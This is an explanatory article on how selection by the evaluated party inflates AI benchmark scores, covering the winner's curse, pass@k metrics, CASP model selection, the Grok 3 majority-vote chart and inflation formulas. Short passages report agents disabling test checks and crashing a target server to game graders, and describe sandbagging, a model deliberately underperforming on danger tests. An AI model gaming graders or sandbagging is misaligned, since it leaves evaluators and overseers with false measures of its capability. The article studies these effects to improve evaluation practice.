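# When the evaluated system influences which of its outputs get evaluated

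## Who chooses the sample, and why it changes what a score means

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves under set conditions. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A grader marks each of the system's answers, and the score is the share that are correct. Organisations choose models by these scores, researchers cite them when claiming a new best result, and funding bodies use them to judge progress, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026).

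A benchmark score uses a sample of a few hundred answers to estimate the quality of the far larger number that users will receive later. The usual arithmetic assumes that whoever ran the test chose which answers to score before knowing how good they were, but that assumption often fails. A developer may test many versions of a model and show only the best. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may attempt a job several times and submit the attempt that went well. Each resulting score can be accurate and still leave the reader with too high an opinion of the system.

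### The parties, the pool and the target

The *evaluated party* is the developer, model or agent being assessed. The *evaluator* is whoever runs the test or relies on its result, so a hospital that picks a model from a published ranking is an evaluator. A *candidate* is any output, run or model variant that the evaluated party could have put forward for evaluation. The *candidate pool* is all the candidates that existed, including those that no outsider saw.

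Outsiders rarely know which models a developer chose from before submitting one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) points out that leaderboard readers take each submitted model to be the only one its developer tested. The leaderboard shows one score per submission. The lower-scoring sibling models stay private, as do their number and their similarity to the submitted model.

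The *target quantity* is the number that the evaluator wants to know, such as the expected accuracy on new tasks when the system gets one attempt at each. It may differ from the reported score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Most people who consult a score care about generalized accuracy, because their own questions are not in the benchmark.

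### Nominating, filtering and resubmitting

Selection by the evaluated party takes three forms. In *nominating*, the evaluated party picks which candidate to enter. Suppose a company trains twelve versions of a translation model, scores all twelve in private, and enters the top one in a public comparison. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes.)

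*Filtering* selects among the answers or runs of a single system. Suppose a medical question-answering model is asked 100 questions, declines 40, and gets 54 of the remaining 60 right. Its maker can truthfully report 90% accuracy on the questions it answered, but a patient who asks one of the 100 at random has a 54% chance of a correct answer.

*Resubmitting* means retaking the test until the result is good enough. Suppose a firm's customer-service agent needs 80% to pass a certification exam. It scores 76, 78 and 77, then 81 on the fourth attempt. The firm changed nothing between attempts, and the certificate shows only the 81.

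### Ten identical models

The effect on a score is easiest to see when the candidates are identical. Suppose ten models would each answer the same 70% of a very large stock of questions correctly. Each model takes its own test of 100 questions drawn at random from that stock, and the developer publishes the highest of the ten scores. Later, all ten take a second test of the same kind, with new questions. The results below are invented but typical of what chance produces.

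| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test (%) | 70 | 66 | 74 | 71 | 63 | 77 | 69 | 72 | 67 | 71 |
| Retest (%) | 72 | 68 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 66 | 71 | 71 |

Model 6 wins the first test with 77%, then drops to 69% on the second with no change in its ability. The first set of questions happened to suit it, and the second was ordinary. Model 5, last on the first test, gains seven points on the second, also because of which questions were drawn. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, the published top score would average about 77% and the winner's retest score would average 70%. This seven-point difference is the *inflation*, the expected amount by which a selected score exceeds the selected candidate's true performance.

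Statisticians call the difference between a score on one batch of questions and the score over the whole stock *sampling error*. Nobody can observe it directly without asking every question in the stock, but its typical size, the *standard error*, can be estimated from the spread of the marks and the number of questions. In the example, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and a test four times as long would halve it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this reasoning to language models by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population. Many models also answer the same question differently on different occasions, which adds a second source of noise. Miller recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is then a 95% confidence interval, which means that intervals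 built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

That guarantee holds for a model chosen before the test. For a single model, the whole interval lies above the model's true score about one time in forty. When ten identical models are tested and only the best score is published, this happens more than one time in five, because a lucky draw by any of the ten can become the published score. Xu and colleagues point out that even if each score on a leaderboard is an unbiased estimate, sorting the scores introduces an error that no single model's standard error can capture.

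### The winner's curse

This error is called the *winner's curse*. Whatever scored highest tends to have been lucky as well as good. The term comes from auctions where all the bidders are guessing the value of the same thing, such as the oil under a stretch of seabed. The highest bidder has usually guessed too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should likewise expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

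*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that picking the top scorer may be a sound decision even though the forecast of how well it will do is wrong. With no other information, a buyer choosing among ten models should still take the one with the best score, but expect it to do worse than the score suggests.

On real leaderboards the effect is smaller than in the invented case, but it is large compared with the margins people argue over. Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation.

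A leaderboard produces this curse even when every developer enters exactly one model, because ranking by score favors models that got lucky. In that case, though, all the candidates' scores are published, and a statistician can use them to estimate the inflation. When the evaluated party selects what to submit, it does so before publication, and readers don't see the candidates it rejected. A reader who sees only Model 6's 77% can't tell whether it was the sole candidate or the best of ten, and the score is more likely to overstate the model's ability if it was the best of ten.

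### What selection is not

Selection is different from *contamination*, though people often confuse the two. *FictionalQA* (2025) defines contamination as the leaking of test items, or other information about them, into a model's training in a way that inflates the score. In one experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. Selection leaves every candidate unchanged and affects only which of them the reader sees. Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination, but it doesn't reduce sampling noise, and Xu and colleagues stress that the winner's curse persists on secret tests.

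The two are harder to separate when the same test guides many rounds of choice. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the correct labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% in the long run. An agent that keeps revising its predictions, and keeps whichever revisions raised its public score, can still push that score above 50%. The gain vanishes on a hidden set of labels. This can happen without any test item entering the training data, because the scores reveal information about the public labels. A research field can do the same thing slowly and in good faith. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), techniques that survive because they did well on a popular benchmark become fitted to it over time, which amounts to contamination.

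Tampering with the grader is also different from selecting which outputs get graded. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test records of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found agents that had switched off the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server that they were supposed to break into by a particular route. They call this *grader gaming*, in which the agent exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high mark without doing the intended task. It accounted for at least 4.8% of the logs on one internal security benchmark. An evaluator can catch this by reading the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. Reading the transcript of a selected run doesn't reveal the selection, because the agent really did the work and the evidence is in the runs that the evaluator never received.

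Selection can produce real gains, because candidates usually do differ. The last confusion is the opposite error of treating every gain from selection as luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticizes private testing but describes choosing among several final variants as a normal part of model development, since each variant may be strong at different tasks. If one of the ten models in the table could truly answer 85% of the questions, it would very probably have come first, and it would have scored about 85% again on the retest. A published maximum mixes real improvement with luck, and fresh data, meaning test items that played no part in the choice, can separate them.

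### When the choice matters to the user

Selecting which output to score is harmless when the same selection step runs, by the same means, each time someone uses the system. If a system writes twenty proofs of a theorem, runs each through a proof-checking program and delivers one that passes, an evaluator who scores only the delivered proof is measuring what a user would get. The same score would be misleading if the developer had used an answer key to pick the best of twenty answers, because users have no answer key and will get an unselected answer.

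Releasing the winning model does not meet that condition. Users of Model 6 get the selected model, but their questions will not be the 100 that happened to suit it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that developers tend to conflate after tuning, which in the paper means searching for the prompt or program that gets the most out of a model. The first is which configuration looked best on the items used in the search. The second is what performance to expect on fresh data if someone runs the same tuning procedure with the same budget and deploys whatever it returns. The two answers are the same when there is no search, but they differ once the search reuses the test items, and a customer needs the answer to the second question.

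### Which way the incentive runs

The evaluated party gains from a high score when it is claiming capability, but may gain from a low one when the test is for danger. AI rules increasingly impose extra scrutiny or restrictions on models above some threshold of ability, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists among its risks a model that deliberately underperforms to stay below that threshold, which is known as *sandbagging*. A developer can get a similar result without any deceit by the model. If the developer of the ten identical models had wanted to look harmless, it could have published only Model 5's score of 63%.

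Safety rules therefore guard mainly against scores that are too low. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. It can be right to report the best of many attempts here, since a determined attacker would also try many times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, and that a few closely studied attempts may be more useful for finding the upper limit of what a system can do.

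Danger tests also require someone to choose which version of a model to examine. Training produces a long series of *checkpoints*, saved versions of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer nominates one of them for testing. Engineers sometimes also use "checkpoint" to mean a *review point*, a moment when an agent offers its work for inspection. The weights stay the same throughout, but the agent influences when the inspector looks and at which piece of work.

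### The order of work

An evaluator who expects such selection should first decide what the score is meant to estimate, because that determines whether a given selection is an error. The evaluator should then fix the candidates, the questions and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result, and control the run so that the evaluated party cannot drop, repeat or swap candidates without leaving a record. Correcting the score for any remaining selection makes sense only after these steps, as does putting bounds on the score when the size of the pool is unknown.

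NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the guidance's stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. When the evaluated party influences the sample, settling that sample should be a separate step. Any correction made at the end depends on knowing how many candidates there were and how they scored, and later analysis can't recover that information if nobody recorded it during the run.

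## Deciding whether to measure one attempt, the best of several, or the whole procedure

A team measuring how well a coding assistant fixes bugs can give it twenty attempts at each bug and record which ones work. The team can use this record to calculate how often a single attempt succeeds, how often at least one of five does, or how often a rule for choosing among five picks one that works. These scores can differ by a factor of three or more, and each describes a different way of using the assistant, so the team should choose the one that matches what users will do.

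### One attempt, or any of several

*pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. It suits a user who asks once and acts on the answer. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a user who can easily check every attempt, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem at all.

Measuring pass@k directly, by making k attempts at each task and checking whether any works, gives results that vary a good deal from one run to the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a steadier estimate along with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents that estimate as the standard method.

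Suppose the evaluator records n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and c of them are correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The incorrect attempts number n − c, so C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no correct attempt. The share of choices with at least one correct attempt is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator averages this estimate over all tasks. The estimate is unbiased because any set of k attempts picked without looking at the results is a fair sample, and the formula averages over every such set. If fewer than k attempts failed, every set includes a success and the estimate is 1.

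If 4 of 20 recorded attempts are correct and k = 5, the chance that five attempts drawn at random all fail is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16, or about 0.28. So pass@5 is about 0.72, while pass@1 is 4/20, or 0.20.

Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 = 0.67 from the observed success rate of 0.20 is a shortcut that gives too low an estimate on average. The error shrinks with more attempts. For the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, with 50 successes in 200 attempts and k = 10, the exact formula gives 0.948 and the shortcut 0.944.

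A benchmark's average pass@1 isn't enough to calculate pass@k, which also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that solves the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt, and never solves the rest, scores 20% on both pass@1 and pass@5. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@5 is 67%.

### Who picks the answer

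A pass@k score measures how well a model does when something can recognise the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. A programmer using the model as an autocomplete tool usually has no tests for the function being written and wants to see only one suggestion.

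That user needs a *selector*, a rule or model that picks one of several attempts without seeing the correct answer. In the example above, suppose the selector picks a correct attempt half the time when the five include one. The user then gets a correct answer with probability 0.72 × 0.5, or about 0.36. The selector is worth having, since a single attempt gives 0.20, but 0.36 is only half the pass@5 score.

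The gap between one attempt and the best of several can be wide. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7%. When the researchers generated 100 samples per problem and used the unit tests to select one, it solved 77.5%. When they selected without using the tests, by taking the sample whose *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) had the highest average log-probability according to the model, it solved 44.5%.

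The selector found a working program on 57% of the problems where one existed. Picking a sample at random would have succeeded on about 49% of them, because on many of those problems a large share of the samples worked. A selector's success rate means little without this comparison. Small details of the rule also matter, since using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of their average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

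Some users do have the oracle. A programmer who writes the tests first can discard every program that fails them, just as a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. For these users, pass@k is close to the right target if their checks are as good as the benchmark's. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem. A wrong program that passes them all counts as a success, and more attempts make this more likely.

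Pass@k is also easy to raise by guessing when there are few possible answers. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 94% of the time.

### Naming a first choice in CASP

Protein scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has been held every two years since 1994. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional structures have been determined in laboratories but not yet published. Research groups predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

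In CASP17, the 2026 contest, each group may submit up to five models (predicted structures) per target, according to the Prediction Center's *Questions and Answers*. The first model is the one the group is most confident in, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The contest therefore records both the quality of each group's first choice and the quality of the best of its five.

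CASP assessors have not always given a group's first model and its best model the same weight. *SELECTpro*, a 2008 paper on choosing among predicted structures, reports that CASP evaluation focused on Model 1. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* also puts the main emphasis on Model 1, and calls it "clearly unfair" to rank one group's single model against another's cherry-picked best of five. In CASP16 (2024), the assessors based the main rankings for single proteins and for protein complexes on each group's best model, and published first-model rankings beside them.

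A best-of-five ranking treats the groups equally, since each has five tries, but it rewards structures that a biologist would not have known to choose. In *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how often each group's first model was the best of its five. Chance would give 20%. Most of the top groups were below 40%, and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, was at 25%. PEZYFoldings reached 58%.

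The groups' ranking depended on whether the assessors scored their best models or their first models. Kiharalab ranked first for complexes across the whole contest on best models, but lower on first models. For single proteins, Yuan and colleagues found that the Yang laboratory led on both measures, but the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second on first models, with no statistically significant gap to the leader.

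These percentages exaggerate the practical loss, because a group's five models are often nearly identical. *A large-scale conformation sampling and evaluation server for protein tertiary structure prediction* reports this gap for two automated entrants in CASP11. Their first models were the best of five on only 43 and 41 of 105 protein domains. Yet on about 80 domains the first model was within 0.02 of the best on GDT-TS, a measure of structural match that runs from 0 to 1. The losses were concentrated in a few bad misses, such as a first model that scored 0.47 when another scored 0.68. An evaluator should report both how often the selector misses the best model and how much quality is lost.

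CASP16 also had a round in which groups had to predict how many copies of each protein a complex contained. Many groups used their five models to try different counts. Most complexes have few plausible counts, so five tries would often include the right one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues therefore scored only each group's first model on this question.

### Every attempt right, or most in agreement

Some users need a system to succeed every time. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund all day cares about the chance that all k attempts are right, often written pass^k. If c of n attempts succeed, the same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k). For example, if 18 of 20 attempts at a task succeed, pass@1 is 0.90 and pass@5 is 1, but pass^5 is only about 0.55. This measure reveals unreliability that pass@k hides, but it is too harsh for a user who can notice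 a failure and try again.

A *majority vote* takes the most frequent answer among k attempts as the system's answer. It needs no answer key, so anyone who can pay for k attempts can use it. It works where identical answers are easy to recognise, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, but is hard to apply to essays or programs. Selectors that compare candidates with one another use a similar idea, and *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* reports that such consensus methods generally performed best at judging predicted protein structures.

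Voting helps only if the wrong answers differ from each other. In the example with 4 correct attempts out of 20, a single attempt is right 20% of the time. If the 16 wrong attempts all gave different answers, a vote among five attempts, with ties broken at random, would be right about 34% of the time. If all 16 gave the same wrong answer, the vote would be right about 3% of the time.

| Target quantity, for 20 attempts with 4 correct | Estimate |
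|---|---|
| One attempt is right (pass@1) | 0.20 |
| At least one of five is right (pass@5) | 0.72 |
| All five are right (pass^5) | 0 |
| Majority vote of five is right | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Best of five, with a selector that finds a correct attempt half the time | 0.36 |

### The Grok 3 chart

A majority-vote score caused a public quarrel in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI announced its Grok 3 models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The AIME is a competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and cons@64 means the consensus, or majority vote, of 64 attempts.

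xAI's chart placed these results beside the score of o3-mini-high, a model from its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI employees objected that the chart omitted o3-mini-high's own cons@64 score, as Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* reported. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures on both bases.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote of 64 (%) |
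|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not on the chart |

With one attempt each, OpenAI's model beat both of xAI's. The vote also reversed the order of xAI's two models, since the smaller Grok did better on a single attempt. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, insisted that the company had done nothing wrong.

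The 93.3% was a legitimate result for a system that answers each question 64 times and takes a vote. xAI named the method in its text, and the vote didn't use the answer key. But the comparison was weak because it set xAI's 64 attempts against another company's single attempt. xAI also told customers to press a "Think" button to use the model's reasoning without stating whether the button would trigger 64 attempts, so it was unclear whether they would get the system that earned the score.

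Later in 2025, xAI published Grok 4's scores separately by configuration, so a reader can match each score to a way of using the system. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports 25.4% on that exam for the model alone, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on a question together.

A careful label can still omit the number of attempts behind a score. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post about xAI's 2026 release of Grok 4.6, quotes the footnote to xAI's results table. For other companies' models, xAI used "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". This is generous to competitors, who hold the top score on seven of the table's ten benchmarks. But the best available result may come from a single attempt for one model and from a vote for another, and the footnote doesn't distinguish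 them.

### Measuring the whole search

Developers also search before the system reaches any user, by trying different prompts, settings and model variants. Even a careful paper can include a small search of this kind. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex with the open model GPT-Neo, they ran GPT-Neo at three *temperatures*, a setting that controls how varied a model's samples are, and reported its best result. This favoured GPT-Neo, the competitor, but its reported score is therefore the best of three configurations on the test itself.

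An evaluator can make the search part of what the score describes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, whose work on tuning separates the winning configuration from the procedure that found it, define the target for a search with budget B as

θ(B) = the expected score, on a new question, of whatever configuration the search returns

The expectation averages over the questions that guided the search, the random choices made during it, and the new question. Calculating θ for several budgets gives a curve that shows how much extra searching helps. If trying 100 prompts yields a system no better on new questions than trying 10, the curve is flat, even though the best score seen during the search usually keeps rising.

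The whole procedure's average score is a suitable target for a customer who will run the same search on its own data, or for a researcher comparing two search methods at equal budgets. Estimating this average directly takes a lot of computation because each repetition requires a new search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' estimator, SIREN, instead uses a frozen shortlist of candidates. A customer buying one finished configuration needs only that configuration's score on fresh data, which may be better or worse than the procedure's average.

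### What a multi-attempt score must state

A reader can interpret a multi-attempt score only if the report states four things.

- **Attempts.** The report should give the number of attempts generated per task and the number that the metric assumes, such as pass@5 estimated from 20. It should also give the sampling settings. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, so its best pass@1 and its best pass@100 belong to two different configurations.
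- **Selector.** "Best of five" is incomplete until the reader knows what did the choosing. A vote, a model's own confidence and a panel of human experts can give very different results on the same five attempts.
- **Access to the grader.** The report should state whether the selector saw the answers, the unit tests or any score computed from them. If it did, the score applies only to users who have an equivalent check.
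- **Cost.** The figure should cover every attempt, including the discarded ones, and the running of the selector. A search done once before release needs a separate figure, because users don't pay for it again with each question.

The pass@1 score should also be reported, so that readers can compare systems whose developers chose different numbers of attempts. xAI labeled its Grok 3 result with the number of attempts and the selection method, a vote, which needs no grader. It did not report the amount of computation, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes the reasoning models as using "a large but unspecified amount of computation".

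## Calculating how much picking the best inflates a score

The ten identical models in the earlier example each answer 70% of questions correctly, yet the highest of their ten scores averages about 77%. That gap depends only on the standard error of each score and the number of candidates.

### Equally good candidates

Suppose n candidates have the same true accuracy, and each score equals that accuracy plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s, the standard error. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error, so

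inflation = s × m(n)

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.

To find m(n), write Φ(z) for the probability that one draw falls below z. All n draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)^n, as Ben-Haim (2019) explains in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its mean is

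m(n) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The result is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before, and going from ten to a hundred adds just under one standard error.

If a benchmark has 500 items and each candidate model has a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, which is 2.05 × 1.54 = 3.2 points. A developer who tests ten such models and publishes the best score can therefore expect to report about 73%.

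The formula also works well when candidates are almost equal. Xu and colleagues calculated an inflation of 1.25 points for two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and the formula gives 1.26 points for two identical models at 50%. In their simulations, the weaker model won 43% of the contests.

### Candidates that share their luck

So far we have assumed that each candidate's luck is independent of the others'. But variants of one model usually take the same test, and if that test happens to be easy, all their scores rise together.

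Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. For variants from one developer, this is the within-family correlation. If r is the same for every pair and is not negative, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance r × s² and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't change which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the private parts compete, which gives

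inflation = s × m(n) × √(1 − r)

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) proved this in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, a paper about studies that select the genes with the largest apparent effects from thousands. At r = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.45, which reduces the 3.2 points in the example to 1.4.

| Candidates | m(n) | Inflation at r = 0 (points) | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.8 |
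|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

It is easy to pick the wrong value of r. Yang and Chen measured it for five variants of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 general-knowledge questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). Across all the questions pooled, the variants' answers correlated at 0.90. But the ranked score was the plain average of the two benchmark scores, so the much shorter GSM8K accounted for 91% of its sampling variance, and on GSM8K the variants correlated at only 0.40. The correlation of the ranked score was 0.46, and using 0.90 instead would understate the inflation by more than half.

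The correlation of 0.46 assumes that a fresh test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen instead let the set of MMLU subjects vary, the correlation rose to 0.92.

For models from different developers, the correlation r between their scores is often near 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the difference between two models' scores on the same test usually has about the same variance as one score alone. The variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r), which equals s², the variance of one score, when r is 0.5.

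An evaluator can raise r by giving every candidate the same items. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tested this in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, using eight configurations of one language model and 64 draws from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When each configuration got its own eight items, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 points on average. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, the excess was 3.1 points. Part of this reduction comes from each configuration answering 64 items instead of eight, which raises the total number of answers from 64 to 512.

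### Splitting the gain into a real part and an inflated part

Candidates usually differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution around the pool's average, with standard deviation t, and the errors are again independent with standard deviation s. The scores then have variance t² + s², and the best of n beats the pool's average by

observed gain = m(n) × √(t² + s²)

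A candidate with a high score probably owes some of it to quality and some to luck. On average the two contribute in proportion to their variances, so quality accounts for a share t² / (t² + s²) of any lead over the average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls this share the reliability of the score and derives the inflation from it. Multiplying the observed gain by each share gives

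real gain = m(n) × t² / √(t² + s²)

inflation = m(n) × s² / √(t² + s²)

If the ten candidates' true accuracies in the 500-item example have a spread of t = 1 point, the best score will average 1.54 × √(1 + 4.2), or 3.5 points, above the pool's average. Higher true accuracy accounts for 1/5.2 of that, or about 0.7 points. The other 2.8 points are luck and will disappear on fresh data.

| Spread in true accuracy, t (points) | Observed gain | Real gain | Inflation |
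|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

When a company defends a high score by saying "we picked our best model", the gain may come from a real improvement, from luck, or from both. The table shows how much of each to expect. If the ten candidates come from one training recipe run with different random seeds, t is probably small and the published gain is mostly luck. Candidates that differ in size or training data may have a t of several points, in which case most of the gain is real. Luck and real improvement contribute equally when t = s.

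Inflation matters most when the developer compares the score with a competitor's. With t = 1 and a pool average of 70%, the developer publishes about 73.5% for a model whose true accuracy is probably near 70.7%. A rival that built one model with a true accuracy of 72%, and tested it once, would score lower more often than not, even though its model is better.

Shared items help here too. Tan and colleagues showed that equally correlated errors produce the same bias as independent errors with variance (1 − r) × s², whatever the candidates' true values. At r = 0.8 and t = 1, the observed gain falls to 2.1 points, of which 1.1 are real. Luck shared by all candidates doesn't affect the differences between their scores, so the developer picks a better model and overstates it less.

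The inflation is negligible only when the candidates' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three candidates with equally spaced true values. With no spacing, the inflation is 0.85 standard errors. With a spacing of one standard error it is still 0.54, not the 0.22 printed in the original paper. It falls to 0.21 at two standard errors and 0.07 at three. When Xu and colleagues gave their two models a gap of ten points, more than four standard errors, the inflation was about 0.01 points.

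### Longer tests and repeated runs

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the inflation for equally good candidates takes four times as many items. If ten such candidates each have 70% accuracy, keeping the inflation in the best score to one percentage point takes about 5,000 items if their errors are independent, or about 1,000 if r = 0.8.

Lengthening the test helps more when candidates differ, because a longer test also picks the winner more accurately. With t = 1 and independent errors, going from 500 items to 2,000 cuts the inflation from 2.8 points to 1.1 and raises the real gain from 0.7 to 1.1. Once s is much smaller than t, the inflation is almost inversely proportional to the number of items.

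Running the same items again is cheaper than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the noise. Wang calls the variation in a model's answers to the same question *prediction noise*, and the sampling error from the choice of questions *data noise*. If a test has q questions and the evaluator averages K runs of each, then

s² = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / q

More runs shrink only the second term. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If both models always give the same answers, every rerun will return the same scores. But the standard error of each score is 5 questions, so another set of 100 could easily put A ahead.

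Reruns can still help a lot when all the candidates are tested on the same items, because much of the luck in which items were chosen then affects every candidate equally. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the data noise in the difference between two models was typically less than half the prediction noise. If the candidates were equally good and had that ratio of noise, unlimited reruns would remove more than half of the inflation. The rest comes from questions that happen to suit one candidate better than another.

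This benefit requires averaging the runs, while choosing the best of them inflates the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent's overall score varied between passes through the benchmark with a standard deviation above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, the least varied setting. A developer who made ten passes and published the best would gain about 1.5 × 1.54 = 2.3 points without changing the agent.

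If a language model grades the answers and favors one candidate's style, that candidate keeps its advantage even on new items and in new runs. Adding more judges helps only if their preferences differ. In Arbuzov's calculation for 20 equally good models, replacing one judge with ten whose preferences correlate at 0.9 roughly halves the overstatement of the winner's score. An unlimited number of such judges would still leave 43% of the original overstatement.

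### Where the formula fails

The direction of the error doesn't depend on the normal curve, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. The winner scores at least as high as the candidate with the highest true value, and its own true value is no higher than that candidate's. The winner's error is therefore at least as large as that candidate's error, which averages zero because nobody chose that candidate by its score. Without a normal curve, the size of the inflation can differ from what the formula gives.

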